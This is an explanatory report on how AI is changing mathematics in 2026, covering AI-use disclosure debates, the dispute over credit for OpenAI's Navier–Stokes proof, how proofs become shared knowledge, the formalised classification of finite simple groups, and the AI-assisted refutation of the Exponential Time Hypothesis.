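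Mathematicians can also use models' knowledge of the literature to credit earlier work. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report finding published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the main database hadn't marked as solved. They were looking for earlier work, which someone hoping for a new theorem has less reason to do.

### Whether authors should have to disclose AI use

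Better disclosure would at least let readers know when to look for missing sources. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls on journals and conferences to urgently require detailed statements, and on researchers to treat them as part of the research rather than a chore. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had long favoured disclosure but became alarmed while helping to select papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference.

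SODA received about 50 per cent more submissions than expected. Of the 42 that Kretschmer had to review, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot. The others took more effort, and one got positive scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. Another team admitted that it had never read its own submission. It wanted to see whether a generated paper could get past human referees, and planned to train its model on the referees' comments.

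SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer thinks the rule failed because it was vague and violators were rarely disciplined, while few of the honest authors gave enough detail to be useful. This failure is good evidence against vague rules but weaker evidence that detailed ones would work, since a team that submits a paper it hasn't read can also submit a false disclosure. Kretschmer doesn't expect disclosure to solve everything, but a detailed statement would at least give a conference clear grounds for discipline if it proved false.

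In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) also worries about enforcement. Turner requires disclosures from students and finds this awkward. Software that detects AI text can't detect an argument that an author got from a model but wrote up alone. Honest authors have to explain themselves and attract suspicion, which dishonest ones avoid by leaving the disclosure box empty. Turner cites Harlan Krumholz, whose cardiology journal doesn't require disclosures because authors are responsible for their papers anyway. But Krumholz makes an exception for AI that helped conduct the research, which authors should still report in the methods section. In mathematics, this exception would cover nearly every disputed use of AI, since finding a proof is the research.

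Mathematicians have their own objection, that anyone can check a proof regardless of where it came from. *The Disclosure Tax*, a post on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, points out that mathematicians don't report which colleague they talked to over coffee or how many attempts failed. That is a fair argument about whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't settle who deserves the credit, which the post identifies as the real source of anxiety. Authors fear that readers will take "AI helped" to mean "AI had the idea".

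Mathematicians have some reason not to disclose their use of AI. SmarterArticles' *Confess and Pay* (2026) describes a study by Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent of how people judge creative professionals who disclose that they worked with AI. Disclosure damaged the reputations of both an Academy Award-winning composer and a first-year music student, and denying any use of AI was no better than saying nothing. Mathematicians may judge differently from music audiences, but Lazić predicts a harsher outcome in mathematics, where nobody will believe that people who have put their names to a partly AI-produced paper wrote their next one alone.

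This penalty is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory. The WashU post compares the situation to a tragedy of the commons. If everyone disclosed, a statement about AI would be as routine as a software citation, but while few people do, each author would rather let somebody else go first. A requirement from all the main journals would remove the reason to wait, at least for authors who comply. Mathematicians seem to have started disclosing already. In De Bie's sample, 44 per cent of papers had some statement about AI, whereas The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why authors aren't disclosing AI use* (2026) mentions a check of 200 articles that found two disclosures.

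Opinions differ on how much a statement on AI use should contain. Some authors told De Bie that they refuse to name the model they used. De Bie recommends naming it, listing the sections or lemmas it contributed to, and saying whether it was used for exploration, proof or review. A free package for LaTeX, the software mathematicians use to write papers, now generates such a list theorem by theorem (CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*).

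Huiberts argues in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* that a list like that distributes credit but doesn't describe a method. Huiberts wants a full section on how the authors used the machine, including which models they tried, how often each one succeeded, what it cost, what hints they gave, and the raw transcripts. Huiberts also wants authors to ask the model afterwards where its ideas came from, and to report whether the answer was true. Only the authors can supply much of this information, because later models may learn from the published paper, and nobody can then repeat the experiment fairly. Huiberts praises Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams for giving such details in a talk and an online note after a recent result on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, but would have liked to see them in the paper.

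## The dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes solution

The medalists wrote, without naming a company, that rushed announcements raise questions of attribution and plagiarism. Many readers must have thought of OpenAI, which three days earlier had announced its Navier–Stokes solution during a public quarrel with two mathematicians who had been doing very similar work. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said that OpenAI had pressed him to leave out his co-author, Levent Alpöge, because Alpöge works for its rival Anthropic. He also asked whether the company had trained its model on the pair's unpublished drafts.

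OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in August. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of posts and statements from the dispute, reports that three mathematicians objected to how the company had presented its ten results that month. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, who thinks the sphere-packing result relied on his 2016 paper, accused OpenAI of "running roughshod over the work of others". The company promised updates in line with academic practice.

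### The problem and the earlier work on it

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The first equation applies Newton's second law to a small piece of fluid, with its acceleration on the left and the forces on the right. The second means that the fluid can't be compressed. A flow has a singularity, or "blows up", if its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't do this, so the question is about the equations.

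The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description gives four versions of the problem. Versions A and B require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth, while C and D require a flow that breaks down. In C and D, the solver may apply an outside force if it is smooth, with no jumps, kinks or infinite values. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D.

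The smoothness condition makes this hard. It is easy to write down a velocity that becomes infinite at noon, put it into the equation and solve for *f*, but the resulting force will usually become infinite at noon too, and so fail the condition. The proof requires a flow for which the enormous terms in the equation cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up.

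The Spanish mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had opened this route. Most researchers were following a computer-based approach that Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had introduced in 2013, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Hou and Luo found a blowup inside a cylinder for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (*ν* = 0). In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needs no computer. By 2023, he and Córdoba, his former adviser, had used it to prove that the Euler equations can blow up under a rough force.

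Their method combines infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a flow with a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the result did not meet the requirements of the Clay problem. Both AI-assisted efforts in 2026 overcame this obstacle. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

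### From rumour to announcement

Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year extending the Spanish pair's method. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, and put their drafts into Codex. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcement and from a four-page statement that Buckmaster published with the papers.

| Date (2026) | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
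| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium Problems, and tries its model on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
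| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking it in Lean and talks to Buckmaster | Both |
| 7 September | Shortly before midnight, Buckmaster posts three papers and his statement | Public |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | Public |

The rumour was wrong in almost every detail. The pair had solved the forced Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes, and Buckmaster describes their work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the story's origin. According to eChai Ventures, every version he traced led back to someone at OpenAI.

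OpenAI gave each version of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. It also set them easier problems, including the Euler question, which nearly 100 agents settled in about 50 hours without using an external force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

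Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had told Alpöge that the proof needed "very little human input". Buckmaster writes that this turned out to be untrue. Bubeck replied that nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Both may be right, since OpenAI says that people steered the search and agents found the argument.

### Whether OpenAI tried to remove Alpöge

TechCrunch reported Buckmaster's charges on 8 September, and Bubeck answered them on X the same day. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* compares the two accounts. Both men say that OpenAI proposed that Buckmaster write up its Navier–Stokes proof, that Bubeck regarded Alpöge's job at Anthropic as an obstacle, and that Bubeck asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career.

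Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". He also recalls Bubeck saying that he could stop being nice if that was what Buckmaster wanted. Alpöge, who was not on the calls but says he overheard a loud conversation in the hallway, wrote that someone had offered a Millennium Prize if he would come off the paper.

Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says he only remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge worked elsewhere, because an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's work. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that he "could not consider Levent to be an independent academic", because he had also learned that the pair used internal Anthropic models. Bubeck says he made the career remark in response to Buckmaster's threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he retracted the remark on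 the spot. He apologised for it publicly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the team had acted with integrity and generosity, and had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize.

One piece of written evidence favours Bubeck. In his first message to Alpöge, he wrote that all the academic accolades should go "to you and Tristan", and he has confirmed that a screenshot of the message is genuine. So he probably didn't set out to exclude Alpöge, though he may have changed his mind during the calls. Nobody has published a recording of the calls, and TNW noted that no independent process had tested either account.

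The two men may also have meant different papers. Buckmaster could be right that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off the Navier–Stokes paper, and Bubeck could be right that he never asked for this on the Euler papers. But that wouldn't fully excuse the offer. Neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had found OpenAI's proof, so if their earlier work entitled Buckmaster to a place on the paper, it entitled Alpöge to one too. OpenAI had an understandable reason to keep a competitor's employee away from its internal model, but that doesn't justify denying Alpöge credit.

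### Whether the pair's Codex sessions helped OpenAI

Buckmaster initially wrote that he had asked whether the model could look up his Codex sessions and was told that it did not do so. When he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the sessions, he got no answer. He said he didn't know whether the company had used the data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

He became more suspicious after reading in OpenAI's announcement that the new model's training had begun on 28 August, by which time the pair already had their Euler proof. He asked publicly whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to scoop that customer. The Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, from 华尔街见闻, later quoted him as saying there was no evidence that OpenAI had done so, but that its methods and the timing strongly suggested it.

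OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that they accessed no specific user data. It points out that the proofs differ significantly, and that its own Euler result doesn't use a force. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that the model ran on secure computers without live access to the web. But the company wrote that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

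According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI later went further, insisting in a statement that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system in any way. By 13 September, Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, was already calling the more cautious wording the company's "initial account". To trust the firmer denial, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI had checked in the meantime.

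Given the dates, the model could have learned from the pair's drafts, but only if their account settings permitted training, OpenAI added the sessions to its training data within days, and the model picked up a difficult idea from a tiny part of that data.

The similarity between the proofs is also weaker evidence than it looks. At a press briefing, Bubeck acknowledged that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, according to eChai Ventures. Buckmaster had called the word "forced" a red flag because he knew of almost nobody else approaching the problem that way. But versions C and D of the official problem allow a force, and OpenAI had assigned agents to both. Those agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could presumably find Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

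It would be much more telling if OpenAI's proof contained a specific device that otherwise appears only in the pair's private drafts. After starting to read the proof, Alpöge wrote that it resembled another Euler proof the pair had more than the one they had published. He didn't accuse OpenAI of copying, and even gave the company "props" for admitting what it couldn't rule out. TNW lists other facts that would help: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. Without these facts, the suspicion is reasonable but unproven.

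### The names OpenAI left out

A less dramatic but better-supported complaint is that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, although Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work. In the announcement, OpenAI covers the history of the problem from Navier and Stokes to Jean Leray's work in 1934, and congratulates Buckmaster and Alpöge. Anyone can confirm the omission by reading the page, without knowing what happened on a private call or in a training run.

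Leaving the two names out was a failure of attribution, not plagiarism. These two had developed the strategy, and far more people read the announcement than will read the proof, so it should have named them, even though a blog post for the general public can't list everyone whose work a proof depends on. Buckmaster did much better, crediting them with the basic idea and writing that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa was gracious, saying "it would have been nice to do this ourselves" but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

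Mathematicians also argued about how much OpenAI had solved. Scientific American reported that the Clay problem as written is solved, but that many experts think of it as being about fluids without an outside force. The official description openly offers the option OpenAI used, so calling it a loophole would be a criticism of the description. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

### The withdrawal from Caltech

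On Thursday 10 September, two days after the announcement, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of the Mathathon, a competition that Caltech students were organising. McKay (2026), in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech ‘Mathathon’*, reports that 100 teams were to propose ways of using AI responsibly to improve human understanding of mathematics. Anthropic was also due to sponsor the two-day event, according to LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

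Current and former Caltech mathematicians had written an open letter accusing AI companies of "a campaign of scientific misinformation about the goals of mathematical research" to advertise products. They also complained that companies announce solutions and leave mathematicians to check, repair and sometimes refute them without pay, authorship or thanks. Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, acknowledged that fast progress would be disruptive and said the company wanted more discussion with mathematicians.

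The withdrawal shows that mathematicians could embarrass OpenAI enough to change its plans. It is not an admission that Buckmaster's charges were true, because the letter was about the industry's general conduct. In October the company pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to the backlash.

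### Whether mathematicians now have reason to keep secrets

Mathematicians can risk discussing unfinished work if they expect to stay ahead on their own ideas for a while. That used to be a fairly reasonable expectation, because a rival who heard about a promising approach might need months to learn the methods. 华尔街见闻 argues that a leading laboratory can now spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake the people who had an idea, which encourages those people to keep it secret.

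This argument doesn't depend on the Codex question. By OpenAI's account, an inaccurate rumour was enough to prompt its Navier–Stokes effort. Just hearing that somebody has solved a problem is useful, because it suggests that an attempt is worth the money.

A public paper can have the same effect. According to a timeline Tao posted in early September, Stadlmann released a preprint on 31 August about gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Stadlmann lowered this bound to 240. Within four days, AI companies were racing to announce their own improvements on social media. Tao also imagined how earlier work on the problem might have gone if today's AI companies had existed then, and in his version James Maynard, who signed the declaration, leaves mathematics.

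Cost limits the danger from the companies, at least for now, because a company is unlikely to spend millions of dollars on a lemma that only 20 people care about. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A much higher estimate of $22.5 million circulated online. It works out at $75 per million tokens for all 300 billion tokens that the agents produced, so it may reflect retail prices and would include the problems the agents failed to solve.

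Those 20 people have more to fear from one another. The August results cost about $2,000, which a colleague or a well-funded student could pay. Expensive problems may also become cheaper to solve. Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets and funds a prize for AI in mathematics, argued that the Navier–Stokes result was only months away on consumer hardware and an ordinary budget.

It is less clear that secrecy works. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked quietly, but word got out. Publishing protected them better, because they posted their forced Euler result before OpenAI's announcement and the company recognised their priority. They had wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable, but under pressure they released an Euler paper that Buckmaster apologised for and said "can only be described as AI slop". The clearest effect of the race on these two mathematicians was to make them publish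 too early, the same haste that the medalists criticise in AI companies.

A company could reduce both pressures by agreeing to wait when it learns that people are close to a result. OpenAI did offer a joint release, but only after its own proof was finished. Buckmaster says that when he wrote on 3 September, the mathematician at OpenAI asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. By then the company had been working on the problem for two days. The mathematician may not have known this, but few researchers will want to describe unpublished work to a company that may already be competing with them.

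Some evidence suggests that mathematicians now share less, but all of it is anecdotal. Litt's colleagues had already stopped discussing unfinished papers by August, so the Navier–Stokes dispute can't have started the trend. The young mathematicians who described the same caution in the MIT survey wrote after the dispute, which may have made them more careful. But mathematicians kept secrets long before AI. Andrew Wiles, for example, worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for years and told almost nobody. Researchers could check whether secrecy is spreading by comparing how many papers end with a list of open questions in the months before and after September 2026.

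## How proofs become shared knowledge, and what AI changes

Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making their proofs readable before anyone else saw them. Even a readable proof is only an early stage in what the medalists call transmission, and they fear that ideas from AI may never get through the later stages. By December 2026 there was some evidence each way. Computer scientists had taken up one major AI proof within days, but many smaller results still had no willing reader.

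### From preprint to textbook

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) starts with the simplest goal of problem-solving, to solve as many open problems as possible, and repeatedly finds that it leaves something out. He ends up with five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, the community digests and accepts it, and it becomes part of the standard theory of its field. He thinks only the first was ever an explicit goal.

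A preprint gives the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the argument. It usually leaves out the approaches that failed and the picture the author had in mind. Some of this comes out in seminars. Thurston estimates in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a lecture, and a few hours or even days for a specialist to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. Conversation is faster because the speaker can draw and gesture, and the listener can interrupt at a step they don't understand.

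The author can also learn from questions. If someone asks what happens without one of the assumptions, the author might discover that the theorem is more general than it looked, or that a step needs repair. Later authors can simplify the proof because they know that it works and which parts matter. People in other fields may notice that a lemma in the middle of the paper solves a problem of their own. A textbook author then has to choose among these versions. At this stage, Tao writes, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

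Évariste Galois's work on polynomial equations took more than a century to go through these stages. In 1831 he explained which equations can be solved using square roots, cube roots and so on. The referee, Siméon Denis Poisson, couldn't follow the argument and recommended rejecting it. Galois died the next year. Joseph Liouville published the manuscript in 1846, Camille Jordan wrote a treatise on the subject in 1870, and Emil Artin gave the theory roughly its modern form in the 1940s. Undergraduates now learn it in a term, helped by an abstract definition of a group, which nobody had written down in Galois's lifetime.

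Tao considers the textbook stage the slowest and most valuable. AI companies also depend on it, because they train their models on theories that people have spent centuries rewriting. In support of this, Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University writes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that practitioners report disappointing results from training on published papers and online forums, so companies paid mathematicians to write new training material.

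### Thurston's two fields

Thurston described how mathematicians can start avoiding a field when one person proves theorems much faster than others can absorb them. His first subject was foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important ones, but he couldn't write as fast as he could prove. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Some colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the subject, and students stopped studying it.

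Thurston thought that foliations still had good questions, and he gave two reasons why mathematicians had left the field. His papers relied on background that few readers shared, so newcomers found the main proofs very hard to learn. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to get credit.

Thurston worked differently on three-manifolds, which are spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point. He conjectured that every such space has a certain geometric structure, and proved this for a large class of them. He then put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. Every couple of months he mailed out notes from a graduate course, to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers typically praised the notes but mentioned that their seminar had needed three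 weeks to work out the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he found that some parts of the proof took two minutes to explain to topologists but an hour to explain to analysts, while other parts were quick for analysts and slow for topologists.

Thurston also held back some theorems so that other people could prove them, and the field thrived. He expected someone to eventually prove the full conjecture by a different method, and Grigori Perelman did so in 2002 and 2003.

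A company that publishes hundreds of thinly explained proofs is like the younger Thurston, except that it can affect many fields at once. But the essay is Thurston's account of his own career, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work on three-manifolds as an example in arguing against speculative mathematics. It adds that he never fully published the proof. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, warn more generally against drawing conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions about proof vary widely.

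Thurston's account also doesn't show whether people left foliations mainly because the papers were hard to read or mainly because he was proving all the theorems. Better explanations might have kept them in the first case but would have made little difference in the second. This matters for AI because a model that explained its proofs well would still leave fewer theorems for people to prove.

### Proofs that few people can follow

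The abc conjecture is about whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with the product of all the primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, each used once. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, much larger than 21. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, smaller than 128. The conjecture is that *c* is rarely much larger than the product. More exactly, if you raise the product to any fixed power above 1, *c* is bigger than the result in only finitely many cases.

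Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof in 2012, in four papers totalling about 500 pages. Only a handful of people can verify or understand it, according to *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023). In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported what they considered a fatal gap, which Mochizuki denied. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives Mochizuki the benefit of the doubt about the proof's validity, but argues that it hasn't had the impact one would hope for because the rest of the community couldn't fully understand the papers.

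This is a fair illustration but weak evidence, since the proof may have failed to spread because it is wrong. The case would support Cohn much better if a computer verified every step of a formal proof and mathematicians still couldn't use the ideas.

By contrast, mathematicians constantly rely on the classification of finite simple groups, though hardly anyone could explain the whole proof. Every finite group, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, is built from simple groups, much as every whole number is built from primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

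These authors worked in different decades and used conflicting notation and definitions. One important gap remained for more than 20 years, until mathematicians filled it with a two-volume work of 1,220 pages, according to the Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). Finding and closing such a gap takes people who know the methods well, and many of those people were growing old. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the project, began rewriting the entire proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared, and the series was still unfinished 30 years later.

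### Cohn's "technical debt"

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, published the essay on Tao's blog four days after the declaration. Its argument has six steps:

1. Mathematics is valuable because of understanding. People without it can't even work out which question they need answered.
2. Nobody gains a deep understanding passively. Readers have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, however good the teacher or the book.
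3. A solution therefore adds much to human knowledge only after many people have done this work.
4. Current AI is much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, so its proofs leave unusually much work to the reader.
5. Mathematicians get less credit for polishing someone else's discovery than for making one, so they have little reason to volunteer.
6. Solutions therefore accumulate faster than people absorb them.

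The title comes from software, where programmers who take shortcuts finish sooner but create "technical debt", code that somebody has to clean up later. In mathematics, the company that takes the shortcut can leave the cleanup to other people. Collas makes the same complaint in economic terms. Machines can now take over the less laborious half of the work, ensuring that a proof is correct, while researchers still have to read the proof, repair it, connect it with other results and teach it.

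Cohn spent years on a sphere-packing problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, and he considers her solution a clear gain for everyone, including himself, because it opened up work he could contribute to. He isn't defending anyone's right to be first. He also admits that human proofs often go through a messy stage, though authors try not to leave them that way.

Cohn's claim about passive learning would apply to any AI, however good. His claims about poor explanations and missing credit describe the situation in 2026 and could soon be out of date. He expects the norms about credit to change, perhaps quickly.

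### What a formal check can settle

A proof can be certain without being very informative. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof, which a computer can verify immediately, is that the formula holds for *n* = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)².

One can also arrange *n*² dots in a square and add a border along two adjacent sides. The border has *n* dots along each side and one in the corner, so adding 2*n* + 1 dots makes the next square. Readers who see it this way can also guess what happens with cubes. A cube grows by three faces, three edges and a corner, so it needs 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1 new blocks. For *n* = 1 to 4, this gives 7, 19, 37 and 61, the numbers Gowers calculated as a child. Lean can certify both arguments, but certification doesn't show which one leads to cubes.

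On 26 October the company Axiom Math released the first complete formal proof of the classification. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the proof, which has 43.1 million lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that independent experts are satisfied with it, and that Axiom says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. The project also exposed a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps of the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, proved the theorem another way and wrote a paper explaining the problem. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the published proof was wrong.

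This success strengthens Timothy Nguyen's point that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they haven't fully understood. Anyone who cites the classification can now trust a computer instead of a few ageing experts, at least on whether the theorem is true. Thurston had already conceded that people sometimes want a result only to "quote it and rely on it", and for them a formal proof is probably better than any check a human referee could do.

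A formal proof doesn't replace experts who can explain the ideas behind a theorem. A mathematician who wants to adapt part of the classification to infinite groups needs to know which ideas would still work there, and can't learn that from confirmation that 43.1 million lines have no errors. Axiom has published an interactive map of the proof, so readers can at least see which results depend on which. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises a larger problem. Formal libraries maintained by agents grow faster than anyone can read them, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a community to "know" a result that none of its members has read.

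Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have made a similar argument since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis described proof as a social process. In their view, people come to believe a theorem after others have read, criticised, generalised and used it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's October release, which it calls industrial pollution. DeMillo and Lipton are right that human attention is limited, but they go too far in calling the results "dead logical artifacts". Later that month, another AI proof became the subject of the kind of social process they describe.

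### How people digested the Exponential Time Hypothesis refutation

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Better algorithms could then reduce the exponent, but it would still grow in proportion to *n*.

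On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes this, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. The exponent in OpenAI's running time is proportional to *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The factor after *n* tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, but the factor shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and still about 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

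By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Both gave up the best possible running time to make the idea clearer, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and the blog was already recommending O'Donnell's version to beginners. OpenAI also arranged for three leading specialists to verify and study its proof. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

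Other readers worked out things the companies hadn't written down. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result is therefore a major advance in theory but has no practical use as it stands. Szeider also checked that the Lean statement matches what OpenAI meant, though with a slightly weaker bound. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) pointed out that the refutation also disproves a related conjecture about satisfying as many conditions as possible, which neither company had mentioned.

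Researchers then needed a replacement for the hypothesis, because hundreds or perhaps thousands of published results assumed it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that dates from 1990 and proves that it is equivalent to ruling out algorithms with an exponent of *n*^(1−*ε*), for any fixed *ε* > 0. The new algorithms don't come close to that, so mathematicians can still use much the same methods to prove that problems are hard, though the conclusions are somewhat weaker.

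People were still digesting the proof in November. A blogger with a doctorate in physics outlined it for lay readers, drawing on graduate-level material (Siggy 2026, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*). A week later, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had found an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and test possible constructions, but say the main ideas are their own.

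In about a month, an AI result had gone through several of the stages that took Galois's theory decades. This is good evidence against the idea that people will ignore any result that comes from a machine, but the case was unusually favourable. Many researchers had built their own work on the hypothesis, so they badly needed to know whether it was true. The refutation also created new work for them, whereas Thurston's theorems on foliations had seemed to leave others little to do. A solution to an obscure problem gives people much less reason to read it.

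There is less evidence that people have digested the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's text is 166 pages, about as long as eight to eleven of Thurston's typical papers. Specialists have a head start because the strategy comes from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Buckmaster's stronger result in November suggests that at least a few people can extend these methods, but they are not typical readers. No short proof comparable to O'Donnell's seems to have appeared yet.

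At the other extreme, some results get no follow-up. Tao writes that the main website for Erdős problems already contains dozens of AI proofs, and that no expert has offered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to do it either.

### Whether AI proofs are harder to read

Many mathematicians complain that AI proofs are hard to read. Three studies from the autumn measured related properties, but none tested how well readers understood the proofs.

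Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Each model could cite Euclid's definitions and axioms and any earlier proposition, but couldn't see his proofs. The proofs in Thomas Heath's English translation, which served as the human version, averaged 314 words, while the models' averages ranged from 375 to 702.

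Definitions and axioms also made up about 40 per cent of the models' citations, compared with 13 per cent in the human version. The models tended to argue directly from these where Euclid would cite a theorem he had already proved. That could help a beginner who doesn't remember the theorem, but it makes it harder for an expert to see how the new result fits with the old ones. Euclid's elementary geometry is very different from modern research, so the same pattern may not hold there.

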